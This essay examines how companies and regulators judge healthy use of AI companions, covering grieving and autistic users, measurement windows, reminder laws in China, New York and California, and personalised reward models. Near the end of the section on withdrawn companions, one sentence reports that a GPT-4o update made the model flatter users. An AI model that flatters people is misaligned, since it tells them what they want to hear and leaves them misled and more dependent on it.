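It is hard to interpret a sign without knowing the person, and the clearest example is a reply that OpenAI published in October 2025 to illustrate good behaviour. The user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them and says it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. It adds that real people can surprise and challenge them, and that "you deserve connection with others too". It ends by asking what makes talking to it feel easier or better.

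The user's message begins "That's why", but OpenAI's example doesn't include the earlier reason this refers to, so three quite different people could have written the same sentence.

The first is a student who has moved to a new city. Every month she hears from five classmates and three relatives. She could ask two classmates and two relatives for help, and she confides in one of each. She is lonely because none of her classmates has become a close friend. The reply may suit her well because it is friendly, doesn't shame her, and may encourage her to invite someone for coffee.

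The second is an autistic adult with a sister and two close friends, which is as much company as he wants. He prefers ChatGPT for long conversations about railway timetables. To him, the word "deserve" implies that he is missing something. If people have always told him to be more sociable, he may hear the same criticism again. He might ignore it, or he might learn to mention his friends whenever he talks to ChatGPT, which would be a form of masking.

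The third is an autistic adult who has the same number of friends and relatives but badly wants more. The reply correctly says that he needs other people, but he already knows that. Telling him that people are surprising may not help if unpredictable conversation wears him out. He might do better with a small group built around an interest, or an online group of other autistic people. A reply that reassured the second man that his preference was fine could leave the third feeling that nobody had noticed he was lonely.

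| | Student | Contented autistic adult | Lonely autistic adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers talking to AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lubben score | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Wants more company | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main obstacle to company | Few close friends nearby | None | Effort of masking |

If all three are equally likely to send the message, ChatGPT cannot work out from it which of them it is talking to. The Lubben scores would not help either, because they class the lonely student as connected and both autistic adults as isolated, although only one of the adults is lonely.

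Asking whether the person has as much company as they want would separate the contented man from the others. There is some support for asking this. Autism CRC's *Understanding loneliness in autistic adults* reports that people who were dissatisfied with their social support tended to be lonelier, whether or not they were autistic. The review *Social Network Structure in Autistic Individuals* (2025) recommends working with autistic people to understand how well they think their networks meet their needs. OpenAI's closing question, about what makes ChatGPT easier to talk to, could then help separate the student from the lonely autistic man. That question is the most useful part of the reply, but it comes after ChatGPT has told the user what they deserve.

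People's answers can mislead as well. Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* describes Elías López, who spent most of his childhood alone and says he always preferred to avoid others. He had also always felt a gulf between himself and other people, and did not learn he was autistic until he was 30. A preference for solitude can be genuine and still come partly from years of being misunderstood. So a chatbot should not assume that someone who once says they are content will always be, but it would need better evidence than their having few friends before contradicting them.

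OpenAI's newer safety tests, in which a simulated user has a long conversation with the model, could check for this directly. Testers could write three simulated users who open with the same sentence and reveal their circumstances only when asked. They would then grade whether the model asks, and whether its later replies to the three differ.

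## Grieving people and the period over which use is judged

Even a conversation that reveals a person's circumstances covers only one evening, and circumstances change. The fifth premise is that people judge a proxy over the right period. A count of hours or visits needs a measurement window, the period over which someone totals it before comparing it with a limit or an earlier figure. Three hours of conversation on a Tuesday may exceed a daily limit but barely change a monthly total.

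The period over which use is judged matters most when someone's life is changing quickly, as it does after a death. A widow who talks to a chatbot every night in March may be getting through the worst weeks or starting to withdraw from other people for good, and she could spend the same number of hours on it in either case.

### How grief changes over time

The psychologists Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut proposed the dual process model of grief, originally to describe the loss of a husband or wife. According to the model, a bereaved person copes with two kinds of strain, one from the loss itself and the other from rebuilding a life afterwards. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night* explains that rebuilding includes practical matters such as who will now file the taxes and cook. People move back and forth between the two, facing the loss at some times and avoiding it at others.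 *Development and evaluation of the Good Grief program for young people* counts distraction from grief as part of rebuilding, and notes that Stroebe and Schut consider this back-and-forth movement, rather than a series of phases, the key to adjusting well.

A chatbot can be part of either kind of coping. The widow might spend Monday evening talking about her husband's last week, Tuesday asking how to fill in the tax return he always did, and Wednesday on a quiz that keeps her mind off him. A proxy based on hours adds the three evenings together. Early on, several weeks of talking only about her loss would not be alarming. In the interviews for *How Do Drug-Death-Bereaved Parents Adjust to Life Without the Deceased?*, coping focused on the loss was typical of the first period. It would be more worrying if she never turned to tasks like the tax return, but only a longer record could show that.

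Offline contact is also hard to interpret soon after a death. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* reports that social withdrawal was common among 17 bereaved adults interviewed in China. A widow has probably lost the person she saw most, so her hours of company drop as soon as her husband dies, however much she uses a chatbot.

Mourners don't necessarily need to detach from the person who died. Many keep up what psychologists call continuing bonds, an inner relationship maintained by looking at photographs, keeping possessions or speaking to the person aloud. According to *Still With Me?*, researchers disagree about whether these bonds are simply a natural way of adapting or can also hold people back. *Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022) reviewed 15 studies and found that people described mostly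 positive experiences. But 13 of the studies were qualitative, and the two quantitative ones were of poor quality. If a widow still talks to her late husband after a year, that isn't a clear sign of trouble, though the research doesn't prove that the habit helps her.

For a minority of bereaved people, grief stays intense enough to disrupt daily life, and clinicians may diagnose prolonged grief disorder. The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, requires at least six months to have passed since the death, while the American manual, DSM-5-TR, requires twelve. A widow in her eighth month could therefore meet the time criterion in ICD-11 but not in DSM-5-TR. *Bereavement issues and prolonged grief disorder* points out that the two manuals also list different symptoms and overlap only moderately.

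About 3–4% of bereaved adults in representative samples probably have prolonged grief disorder, according to Eisma (2026), in *On estimating ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR prolonged grief disorder prevalence*. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Global prevalence of prolonged grief disorder during the COVID-19 pandemic*, give a far higher estimate of about a quarter of people bereaved in the pandemic. Eisma objects that at least 10 of their 13 studies used convenience samples, which tend to attract people strongly affected by a death. In an earlier review of 24 studies, such samples gave a rate of 16%, compared with 5% for random samples. Rates also vary with the kind of death. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites rates of 9.8% after natural deaths and 49% after unnatural or traumatic ones, though these figures may also be inflated because participants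 volunteered.

### Talking to a chatbot about a loss

Bereaved people use chatbots in two main ways. Some talk to a general or companion chatbot about their loss, and others talk to a system made to imitate the person who died. Most research on both uses interviews and one-off surveys.

Empathy (2026), a company that sells bereavement support, commissioned a survey of 6,002 bereaved adults in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom in May 2026. Nearly one in four AI users had turned to AI during bereavement, and 97% of those reported a positive impact, according to the company's *Grief in the Age of AI*. The uses ranged from emotional comfort to practical guidance, so a positive answer could mean that a chatbot had eased someone's loneliness or explained how to close a bank account. Empathy also questioned people only once.

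A chatbot's advice can also involve a judgment about timing. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, includes sample replies about uncomplicated bereavement, or grief that follows an ordinary course. The models suggested counselling and support groups, and one also listed a therapy for complicated grief among the reasonable options. The examples don't show how often this happens, but treating ordinary grief as a disorder is the same mistake as limiting a grieving person's chatbot use too soon.

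The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes Danielle Jacobson, 38, who was using ChatGPT's voice feature seven months after her husband died. She had created "a supportive AI boyfriend" to talk to over dinner because she was lonely. Seven months is long enough to meet the time criterion in ICD-11, but neither manual lists talking to a chatbot over dinner as a symptom. What she did in the following months would determine whether the chatbot was helping her through a bad year or replacing dinner with other people.

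*The "Conversation" about Loss* (Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence, from interviews with ten mourners, nine of them men. Most used Replika or Project December, a service that can simulate a particular person. One widower, who had used a Replika romantic partner for two and a half years, said he had been close to suicide and believed the chatbot had saved his life. With its encouragement, he began going to his parents' house for coffee and later to restaurants, and he made new friends. A company that judged him by how long he had used the app would have concluded that he couldn't let go, although his contact with people was growing.

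His account doesn't show that Replika caused his recovery, since many widowers start going out again without a chatbot. Xygkou and colleagues recruited people who were already using chatbots, partly through forums devoted to them, so they probably missed mourners who had tried one and disliked it. Some interviewees were still wary. One man said grieving people are not in the right state of mind and might use a chatbot in a way that harms their grieving.

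### Talking to an imitation of the dead

Researchers call systems that imitate a dead person griefbots, deadbots or generative ghosts. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) let 16 bereaved people try two versions for about 20 minutes each, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them. GPT-4 wrote the replies from participants' descriptions, and a researcher checked each reply before sending it.

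Participants were largely positive. Most found the version that spoke as the dead person more immediate, and one woman said it gave her the closure she had badly needed. Participants also worried more about dependence with this version, often on someone else's behalf. One thought her brother, who was still asking months later how their grandmother could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an answer.

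Only two of the 16 deaths had happened within the past year, and nobody in the study had lost a spouse or partner. The results therefore provide little evidence about how a new widow would respond, and a single session can't show how nightly use would affect her. Manning and colleagues call for research on longer use, and The Debrief reports that the team plans to study it next.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used such imitations for one month to two years. Seventeen had used Doubao, the general-purpose chatbot also popular among the older people surveyed in Guangzhou. A company can't assume the two uses happen in separate products, because anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot to speak as their grandmother.

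Most participants reported emotional relief. One had felt guilty for thinking that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead, and said that talking to the imitation felt like being forgiven. Another called it a crutch that could support her for a moment. But when she showed the chatbot an old photograph, it described her refusing to wear her scarf on a windy day and wrapping it around her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten the event or the chatbot had invented it. Li and Lan warn that prolonged reliance could distort memories or help people avoid facing the loss.

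Nine of the 26 had used an imitation for a year or more, but the study excluded anyone who had stopped within a month, so that share doesn't apply to all users. Undark (2024) quotes Xygkou as saying that most of her interviewees talked to the characters for less than a year, as a transitional stage when grief was most intense. The longest use in her study was also among the lightest. A software engineer had kept a simulation of his father for five years and now opened it mainly on special days so that his daughter could talk to the grandfather she had never met.

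None of these studies measured grief symptoms repeatedly in the same people. In 2025, *Mental Health Professionals’ Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children* noted that nobody had yet tested the psychological impact of griefbots. *Digital grief technology to support bereavement* (Soh, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 articles and found reductions in grief and depression, as well as a risk of overreliance. But the review covers online therapy, support groups and virtual reality as well as chatbots, so the benefits may come mainly from the other technologies.

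Longer studies of bereaved people are feasible. *A 1-year follow-up of the My Grief app for prolonged grief* measured symptoms after 3, 6 and 12 months among people with access to the app, which is not a chatbot. HealthDay's *Psychotherapy can improve grief disorder for bereaved persons* (2026) summarises a review of 169 randomised trials of bereavement care. The trials covered treatments from psychotherapy to music, but the summary doesn't list chatbots among them.

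### One widow's year

An invented example shows how much the choice of period matters. A woman uses a chatbot for 2 hours a week until her husband dies. The table gives her average weekly hours in each month after his death. In the first version her use keeps falling, and in the second it stops falling after six months.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
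| Use falls | 18 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Use stays high | 18 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Suppose a company is choosing between three rules. A weekly limit flags any week in which she uses the chatbot for more than 10 hours. A monthly trend rule flags any month in which she averages more than 10 hours a week and her use hasn't fallen from the month before. A yearly comparison flags her if her weekly use in month 12 is more than 5 hours higher than in the month before the death. If her use each week matches the monthly average, the rules give these results.

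| Rule | Use falls | Use stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly limit | Flags every week of months 1 to 6 | Flags every week of the year |
| Monthly trend | Flags months 1 and 2 | Flags months 1 and 2, then every month from month 7 |
| Yearly comparison | No flag | Flags at the end of month 12 |

The weekly limit is the quickest, but for the first six months its flags are the same in both versions, and the company would treat her as a problem in either one. In month 7, the flags stop in one version and continue in the other. A four-week trial, like the general chatbot trials described earlier, would end long before then.

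The monthly trend separates the versions at the end of month 7. But real use would be less smooth, since the dual process model predicts that people swing back towards the loss, and a wedding anniversary could easily keep one month's use as high as the previous month's. If the company waited for three months in a row without a fall, it would ignore most of these swings, along with the rise in months 1 and 2, and would flag the lasting use at the end of month 9.

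The yearly comparison gives the right answer about her hours in both versions, but only six months after the versions diverge, and only if the company compares single months. Her average over the whole year is 11.2 hours a week in the first version and 14.2 in the second. A company that compared these averages with her earlier 2 hours a week would flag her in both versions, even though her use in the first is almost back to that level by month 12.

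All of this assumes that the company knows when her husband died and how much she used the chatbot before then. If she opened her account after the funeral, the company has no earlier figure to compare with. If her use had already risen while she was nursing him, the baseline would be unusually high.

### Acting too early or too late

A company that acts in month 1 will disturb many people whose use would have fallen anyway, but waiting until month 12 leaves the rest without help for most of a year. In that time, friends may stop inviting them and the habit may become harder to change.

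Suppose 1,000 widows have the same pattern of chatbot use for the first six months, and then use stays high for 40 of them. The 4% figure is only illustrative and is borrowed from the prevalence of prolonged grief disorder. Intervening in month 1 would reach 960 women who didn't need it and 40 who might have, a ratio of 24 to 1. It would do more good than harm overall only if the average benefit to the 40 were more than 24 times the average harm to the others. If use stayed high for 200 of the 1,000, the benefit would only need to be more than 4 times the harm.

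Nobody knows the real proportion. It could be well above 4%, because people who grieve most intensely may also be the most likely to turn to a chatbot every night. But the calculation shows why the answer depends on what the company does. Asking a widow how she is sleeping, or whether anyone is visiting this week, does her little harm and could be worthwhile in month 1. Cutting her off at eleven at night does much more harm, and if the chatbot speaks as her husband, it might feel like losing him again. A company would need stronger evidence before cutting her off, and that evidence takes longer to collect.

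Some signs require an immediate response. The time criterion for prolonged grief disorder limits when clinicians may diagnose it and is not a reason to delay helping a mourner. A widow who writes in her second week of mourning that she wants to die needs help that night, however many hours she has spent with the chatbot.

Setting the period over which use is judged also means deciding how long grief ought to last. *Never say goodbye* (2026), a study of documentaries and the websites of six AI grief services, argues that both present grief as a technical problem to solve or avoid. A company that sent a warning in month 7 because someone's use had stopped falling could give a similar impression. A man interviewed by Xygkou and colleagues, whose fiancée had died eight years earlier, complained that society expects people to move through grief and reach closure.

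Measuring use over a longer period also doesn't show what the chatbot has replaced. A widow who still uses it heavily may be seeing her friends as often as before, while one who uses it less may have stopped talking to anyone.

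## What uniform limits and reminders do to the people they misjudge

The five premises concern whether a target is right for a given person. A wrong target harms someone only when a company or regulator acts on it, and how much depends on the action. A uniform rule sets one threshold and one response for everyone. If one company shows a pop-up after two hours and another ends the session, they misjudge the same people. But a contented user can close a pop-up in a second, while ending the session might deprive an isolated man of his only conversation of the day.

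### What the rules require

China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, teaching tools and customer service unless these also provide such interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, sets out two reminders. After every two hours of continuous use, a provider must remind the user to watch the time. If it finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also point out, in a pop-up or another prominent way, that AI is generating the conversation. The measures don't define excessive dependence or give users a way to opt out of either reminder.

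Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) treats the time reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence. The translation supports the wider reading, that the reminder applies to all users, because it mentions dependence only in an earlier sentence about a separate duty.

The government had considered stricter rules. Its draft of December 2025, reproduced in Huanqiu's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), required providers to tell users to pause after two hours. It also banned services from imitating the relatives of older users, which would have stopped a widow of 80, but not a widow of 40, from talking to a simulation of her husband. The final measures drop the ban. For older users, they require guidance on healthy use, prominent risk warnings and prompt answers to questions and requests for help.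 Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the measures also encourage companies to develop companionship for older people and support for people with special needs.

New York requires reminders for companion chatbot users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the relevant section of state law, requires an operator to tell users at the start of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. The operator need not give this opening notice more than once a day, but it must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The section doesn't require the operator to suggest a break.

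California's SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the operator must remind them to take a break and tell them that the chatbot isn't human. It must do this "by default", which suggests that someone can switch the reminder off, though the clause doesn't specify who. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025, would have required operators to remind all users every three hours that the chatbot isn't human.

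ChatGPT's break reminders also depend on time. OpenAI shows them in long sessions, regardless of what the user is talking about.

| Rule | Who gets the reminder | Trigger | Message | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, time | All users of companion services | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Watch the time | None in the measures |
| China, dependence | Users who seem dependent or addicted | Provider's judgment | AI is generating the content | None in the measures |
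| New York | All users of AI companions | Start of use and every 3 hours | This is not a human | None in the section |
| California | Known minors | Every 3 hours | Take a break; this is not a human | Implied by "by default" |
| ChatGPT | Users in long sessions | Length of session | Take a break | A user can carry on |

### How the clock treats different users

The Chinese and New York rules count continuous use, so two people with the same total can receive different reminders. Suppose a woman talks to a companion chatbot for just under ten hours without stopping. In China, she would get reminders after two, four, six and eight hours. In New York, she would get a notice at the start and again after three, six and nine hours. If she split the same time into ten sessions, she would get no time reminders in China, and in New York the operator would only have to show her the first notice of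 the day. Neither rule specifies how long a break must be to restart the count.

A woman whose disability slows her typing may need three hours for a chat that takes other people 30 minutes. She would then be due a reminder under both rules.

A reminder can also be far too weak. The 84-year-old woman in Hubei who spent up to ten hours a day with AI characters could now expect several reminders a day, if her service falls under the measures, but she could dismiss them all. The measures require a provider to intervene, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, when it finds that a user is suffering a serious financial loss. But they don't specify how large the loss must be, or whether money paid to the provider counts.

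New York's law may also apply to ElliQ, a talking device that the state gives to isolated older residents, since it starts conversations and keeps people company. Active users interact with it for about 23 minutes a day, so they would almost never get the three-hour notice. But they could get the opening notice every day, even though they presumably already know that it isn't a person.

### Whether reminders can do harm

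Supporters of the New York law expect reminders to help even people who already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assemblymember Alex Bores argues that these people still begin to treat the AI as human, and that a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo dispute this in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (Trends in Cognitive Sciences, February 2026). They argue that reminders are unlikely to do much for users who deliberately seek out a chatbot for conversation, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. These users already knew it was a chatbot when they chose it, so they learn nothing new from the reminder.

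A notice that the chatbot isn't human may also hurt an isolated person. In comments that Urban Milwaukee published, Laestadius describes someone who feels supported only by a chatbot. If a woman has just told a chatbot something she can't tell anyone else, the notice may remind her that she has nobody else to tell. According to The Independent, this distress could add to whatever led her to confide in the chatbot.

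In University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Campos-Castillo suggests that a reminder that the chatbot exists somewhere else might strengthen a person's wish to join it there. She cites a young person who died by suicide and had expressed a wish, in a final message, to join the chatbot in its reality. One message can't show that a reminder contributed to the death, or how common such thoughts are.

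Most of this is inference. Michigan State University (2026) describes the paper as a commentary, and its authors ask other researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. Their argument is a good reason to test reminders before making them more frequent, but it doesn't show that the existing ones do more harm than good.

Bores and his critics may also be right about different people. He describes an attachment that is still forming, while they are concerned with people who already rely on a chatbot. New York's reminder schedule is the same for both groups. A reminder in the first week might keep a student from becoming attached, but the same reminder a year later might upset a widower without loosening his attachment.

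The subject of conversation probably matters too. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do less harm when a conversation is less emotional, but reminders sent on a timer could interrupt someone choosing a recipe or someone describing a panic attack. China's dependence reminder doesn't follow a timer, but it goes to the users who Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear will take it worst. These users need the reminder most if Bores is right, but are the most likely to be hurt by it if his critics are right. It would also reach many contented users, since most such flags are false alarms when dependence is rare.

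A provider could help settle this by randomly assigning users to the standard notice, a gentler wording or a notice that waits until an emotional conversation has ended. It could measure their distress that evening, then their attachment and their contact with other people several months later. In New York, users in the delayed group would still need their notice within three hours, and the provider could not lawfully include a group that gets no notice. In California, it could include such a group of adults, as long as it made any disclosure the law requires there.

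Researchers could also compare adults in the two states before and after New York's law took effect. That comparison would fail if companies showed the New York notice nationwide to avoid running two versions.

### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Some companies have gone well beyond reminders. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed, restricted or ended an AI companion. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 of them. Character.AI, for example, limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and later ended their access to open-ended chats. Replika removed erotic role-play. OpenAI began moving some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to other models, and some users complained that this interrupted conversations with a model they had chosen for emotional support.

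OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Although Do and colleagues class the change as product development, not safety, it shows how people react when a company suddenly takes away a model they rely on. Users protested that they had lost a friend or companion, though many had also used GPT-4o for practical tasks. A study by Lai, which Do and colleagues cite, found that opposition to the removal reflected both kinds of reliance, and that people's judgment of the change depended partly on whether they had a choice.

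To measure reactions more widely, Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, covering 19 of the 30 cases. They scored posts from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it for signs of distress such as anxiety, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They used three other communities, devoted to films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to help estimate what would have happened without the change.

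Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the changes. Several of these increases were larger when a platform removed or severely restricted the features that sustained people's relationships with their companions. Reactions were also worse on several measures when support during the transition was poor.

These results describe communities rather than individuals, so a forum's average level of distress would rise if angry users joined to protest, even if nobody's mood had changed. The choice of cases also favours upsetting changes, because Do and colleagues included a case only if users had lost all access to a companion or there was a documented negative reaction. The study therefore can't show how often a change to a companion causes distress, but it gives good reason to take the distress seriously when it occurs.

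Distress at losing a companion also doesn't show that the companion was good for people. Someone may be miserable after losing a kind carer or after giving up cigarettes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, so some users who were upset at losing the model later may have become attached to being told what they wanted to hear. Others may have lost something that was helping them through a bad year.

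Researchers would learn more from the months after someone loses a companion than from the first two weeks, because contact with friends should recover if the companion had been replacing people. But some people don't stop using companions when they lose one. In a study by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion service that closed, participants often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A researcher who tracked only the original service would count them as having stopped using companions.

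The Reddit analysis combines everyone in a community, so it can't show how disabled or neurodivergent users fared. The autistic businesswoman in Hollis's study, who lost her Replika partner after a software update, shows that some atypical users suffer badly. Her case doesn't establish how many of the protesters were in a similar position, or whether they were more distressed than the rest.

Even when a company is confident a change is right, it can make the change less painful by warning users first. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end, and the warning helped strongly attached people most. China's measures similarly require providers to announce the closure of a service in advance if they can. The Reddit study ends before those measures took effect, but TechRadar's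 *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* reported in August 2026 that they were already affecting China's companion industry.

### The case for uniform rules

A regulator can enforce a uniform reminder without knowing anything about the people who see it. To check compliance with New York's law, an official can open an account, talk for three hours and see whether the notice appears. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. China's dependence reminder is much harder to enforce, because an official would have to decide whether the provider should have recognised a particular user's dependence.

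Vague rules can also push companies towards uniform treatment. In California, an operator must tell adults that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would believe it was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies may want to make the disclosure anyway, given the risk of lawsuits. If they do, users get much the same notice as under a uniform rule, but companies are less certain what the law requires.

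Uniform rules also spare people from having to disclose sensitive information. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's measures because they classify users only by age. They accept this is easy to administer but object that it overlooks disabled people and people in fragile mental health. They propose that providers also consider a user's mental condition, based on medical records that the user or a guardian chooses to supply, or on questionnaires and behaviour.

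Dong and Wang's proposal shows the drawbacks of more precise rules. They acknowledge that a person's mental condition is sensitive information and that a diagnosis can go out of date, so they want strict limits on the use of the results and a right to human review. But a provider would still need the agreement of a nominated contact before offering companionship to someone with an intellectual disability or a mental health problem. They describe this contact as an aid to the user's decisions, not a barrier to access, but the contact could block access by refusing consent. A woman who turned to a chatbot because her family wouldn't listen might have to ask one of them for permission.

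People get a uniform reminder without asking for it, which matters because those who most need help may not think anything is wrong. The researchers who described the Hubei case in The Tribune suggest that lonely people can enter a "loneliness spiral", in which loneliness makes them more alert to signs of rejection, so they turn to a chatbot that seems safer than other people and remain lonely. Someone in this position has little reason to request a limit, because the chatbot feels like the solution.

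The researchers argue that restrictions like China's can help break the spiral by making people reconsider whether to install a companion app or make time for a friend. The spiral is a hypothesis, and the remedy assumes the person has a friend to see. But isolated people can also be caught in such a spiral, and a rule that exempted everyone who seemed contented would probably miss many of the people caught in one.

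A reminder that everyone receives is also less likely to embarrass anyone. A man who knows that every user sees the same message after two hours has no reason to feel accused. But if he knows that only people who seem addicted get it, he may conclude that the company has been judging his private conversations, and he may hide his feelings from the chatbot in future.

A cap has all these advantages too, since a regulator can check a two-hour cutoff as easily as a reminder. But a cap is far worse for the people it misjudges, and the Reddit study suggests that people react worse when a restriction interferes with their relationship with the chatbot.

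Some uniform rules restrict the company instead of the user, so they require no judgment about who is using a chatbot too much. China's measures prohibit providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact. They also require an easy way to leave and forbid providers from prolonging a conversation to keep a user who has asked to end it. A housebound woman who talks to a companion all evening loses nothing under such rules.

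## Setting a separate target for each user

Rules that restrict the company protect a housebound woman and a busy student alike, but they don't settle whether a chatbot should encourage either of them to log off. To treat the two differently, a company needs targets that vary between users. It could set a target for each group of users, or one for each user based on that person's baseline, circumstances or stated goals. The table lists five options, from least to most specific.

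| Option | Example | What the company must know | Whom it can still misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the worst-off group | Release the version with the highest lowest-group average | How each group fares | People unlike the rest of their group |
| Threshold by group | Later break reminders for people who type slowly | Each user's group | People unlike the rest of their group |
| Change from own baseline | Ask a question when weekly use doubles | Each user's past use | People whose usual use is already harmful |
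| Stated goal | See my sister twice a month | The goal and the progress made | People who have stopped hoping for more |
| Chosen mode | A chatbot that challenges the user | The user's choice | People who don't choose the mode they need |

### Protecting the worst-off group

Suppose a company has several versions of a model and knows the average wellbeing that each would produce in each group of users. Under the worst-off rule, the company notes the lowest group average for each version and chooses the version where that figure is highest:

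chosen version = the version that maximises (lowest group average)

In an invented example, most users average 7.0 out of 10 for wellbeing and isolated users average 5.0. A new version that shortens conversations would raise most users to 7.2 and lower isolated users to 4.0. A company that compared versions by their lowest group average would keep the existing one. If isolated users were 5% of the total, the new version would have the higher overall average.

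The rule protects people who are badly off, but a change may harm other people instead. Suppose the smaller group were contented autistic users, and the new version lowered their average from 8.5 to 7.5. The lowest group average would rise from 7.0 to 7.2, so the company would still release the new version. It could avoid this by applying the rule to changes in wellbeing, but then a loss of 0.01 points in one small group would block a large gain for everyone else.

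In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to language models, using people's preferences between answers instead of their wellbeing. They proved that a single reward model must fit a group with unusual preferences badly, and that the minimum error grows as the group's share of the population shrinks. They then tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

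By the minority's standards, a model trained with the worst-off rule beat the original model 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on the lopsided single reward. By the majority's standards, the rates were 57.5% and 55%, so the majority did not lose out. But the users were simulated, with tastes that the researchers had chosen to differ, and real groups may not be as easy to satisfy together.

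The standard method needs a group label for each training example, as *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) explains. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also gives the model information about the user's group, so it can answer different groups differently. For the people whom average targets misjudge, the labels would be things like a disability, a diagnosis or a recent bereavement. Many users would not want to disclose these, and some autistic adults don't know that they are autistic.

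Chakraborty and colleagues developed an algorithm that groups users without labels. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds, though the researchers had set the number of groups in advance. With real users, it would group people who like similar answers, even if a change affects them differently. For example, a contented autistic man and a lonely one might end up in the same group because both prefer long, literal replies about trains.

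### Thresholds, baselines and stated goals

A company can set thresholds by group without measuring how well each group is doing. It might show a break reminder after two hours to most users and after four to those who say that a disability slows their typing. This would correct the obvious error of treating slow typing as overuse. A single threshold for autistic users would work less well, because some have as much social contact as they want while others badly want more.

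Comparing users with their own past requires no labels. It also partly solves the problem of measurement equivalence, because a constant error in someone's answers doesn't affect the change from month to month.

But someone's usual use may already be harmful. The 84-year-old woman in Hubei would not be flagged if she stayed at ten hours a day. A baseline that moves with the user can also hide a slow rise. If a company flags any month in which use rises by more than 20%, someone whose use grows by 10% a month could go from one hour a day to more than three in a year without being flagged.

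A stated goal adds information that usage logs don't contain. Someone who wants to see her sister twice a month can tell whether a chatbot is helping, however long she spends using it. There is some evidence that people's stated preferences for AI are stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 530 people what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Goals for one's own life may change faster, especially after a death.

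The same participants rated methods that rely on their explicit choices as more acceptable (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than methods that infer their preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits (about 52).

### What researchers have tested

To train a chatbot towards personal targets, developers need a reward that differs between users. Several recent projects have tried, with modest success, to build reward models that predict a particular person's preferences.

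*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 test cases, each with a user's question and two answers. Human graders rated both answers as accurate and helpful, but one met the user's personal criteria and the other was written to ignore them. The best reward model picked the answer that met the criteria 76% of the time in its strongest subject area, where guessing would give 50%. It did not see the user's history, so it was probably relying partly on criteria that many people share. Reward models tuned for personalisation did worse, at 68% or less, though the data included only one question per user, which gave them little to learn from.

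*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models' scores correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. Trained human raters agreed with one another only moderately, and the paper concludes that the user should ideally be the judge.

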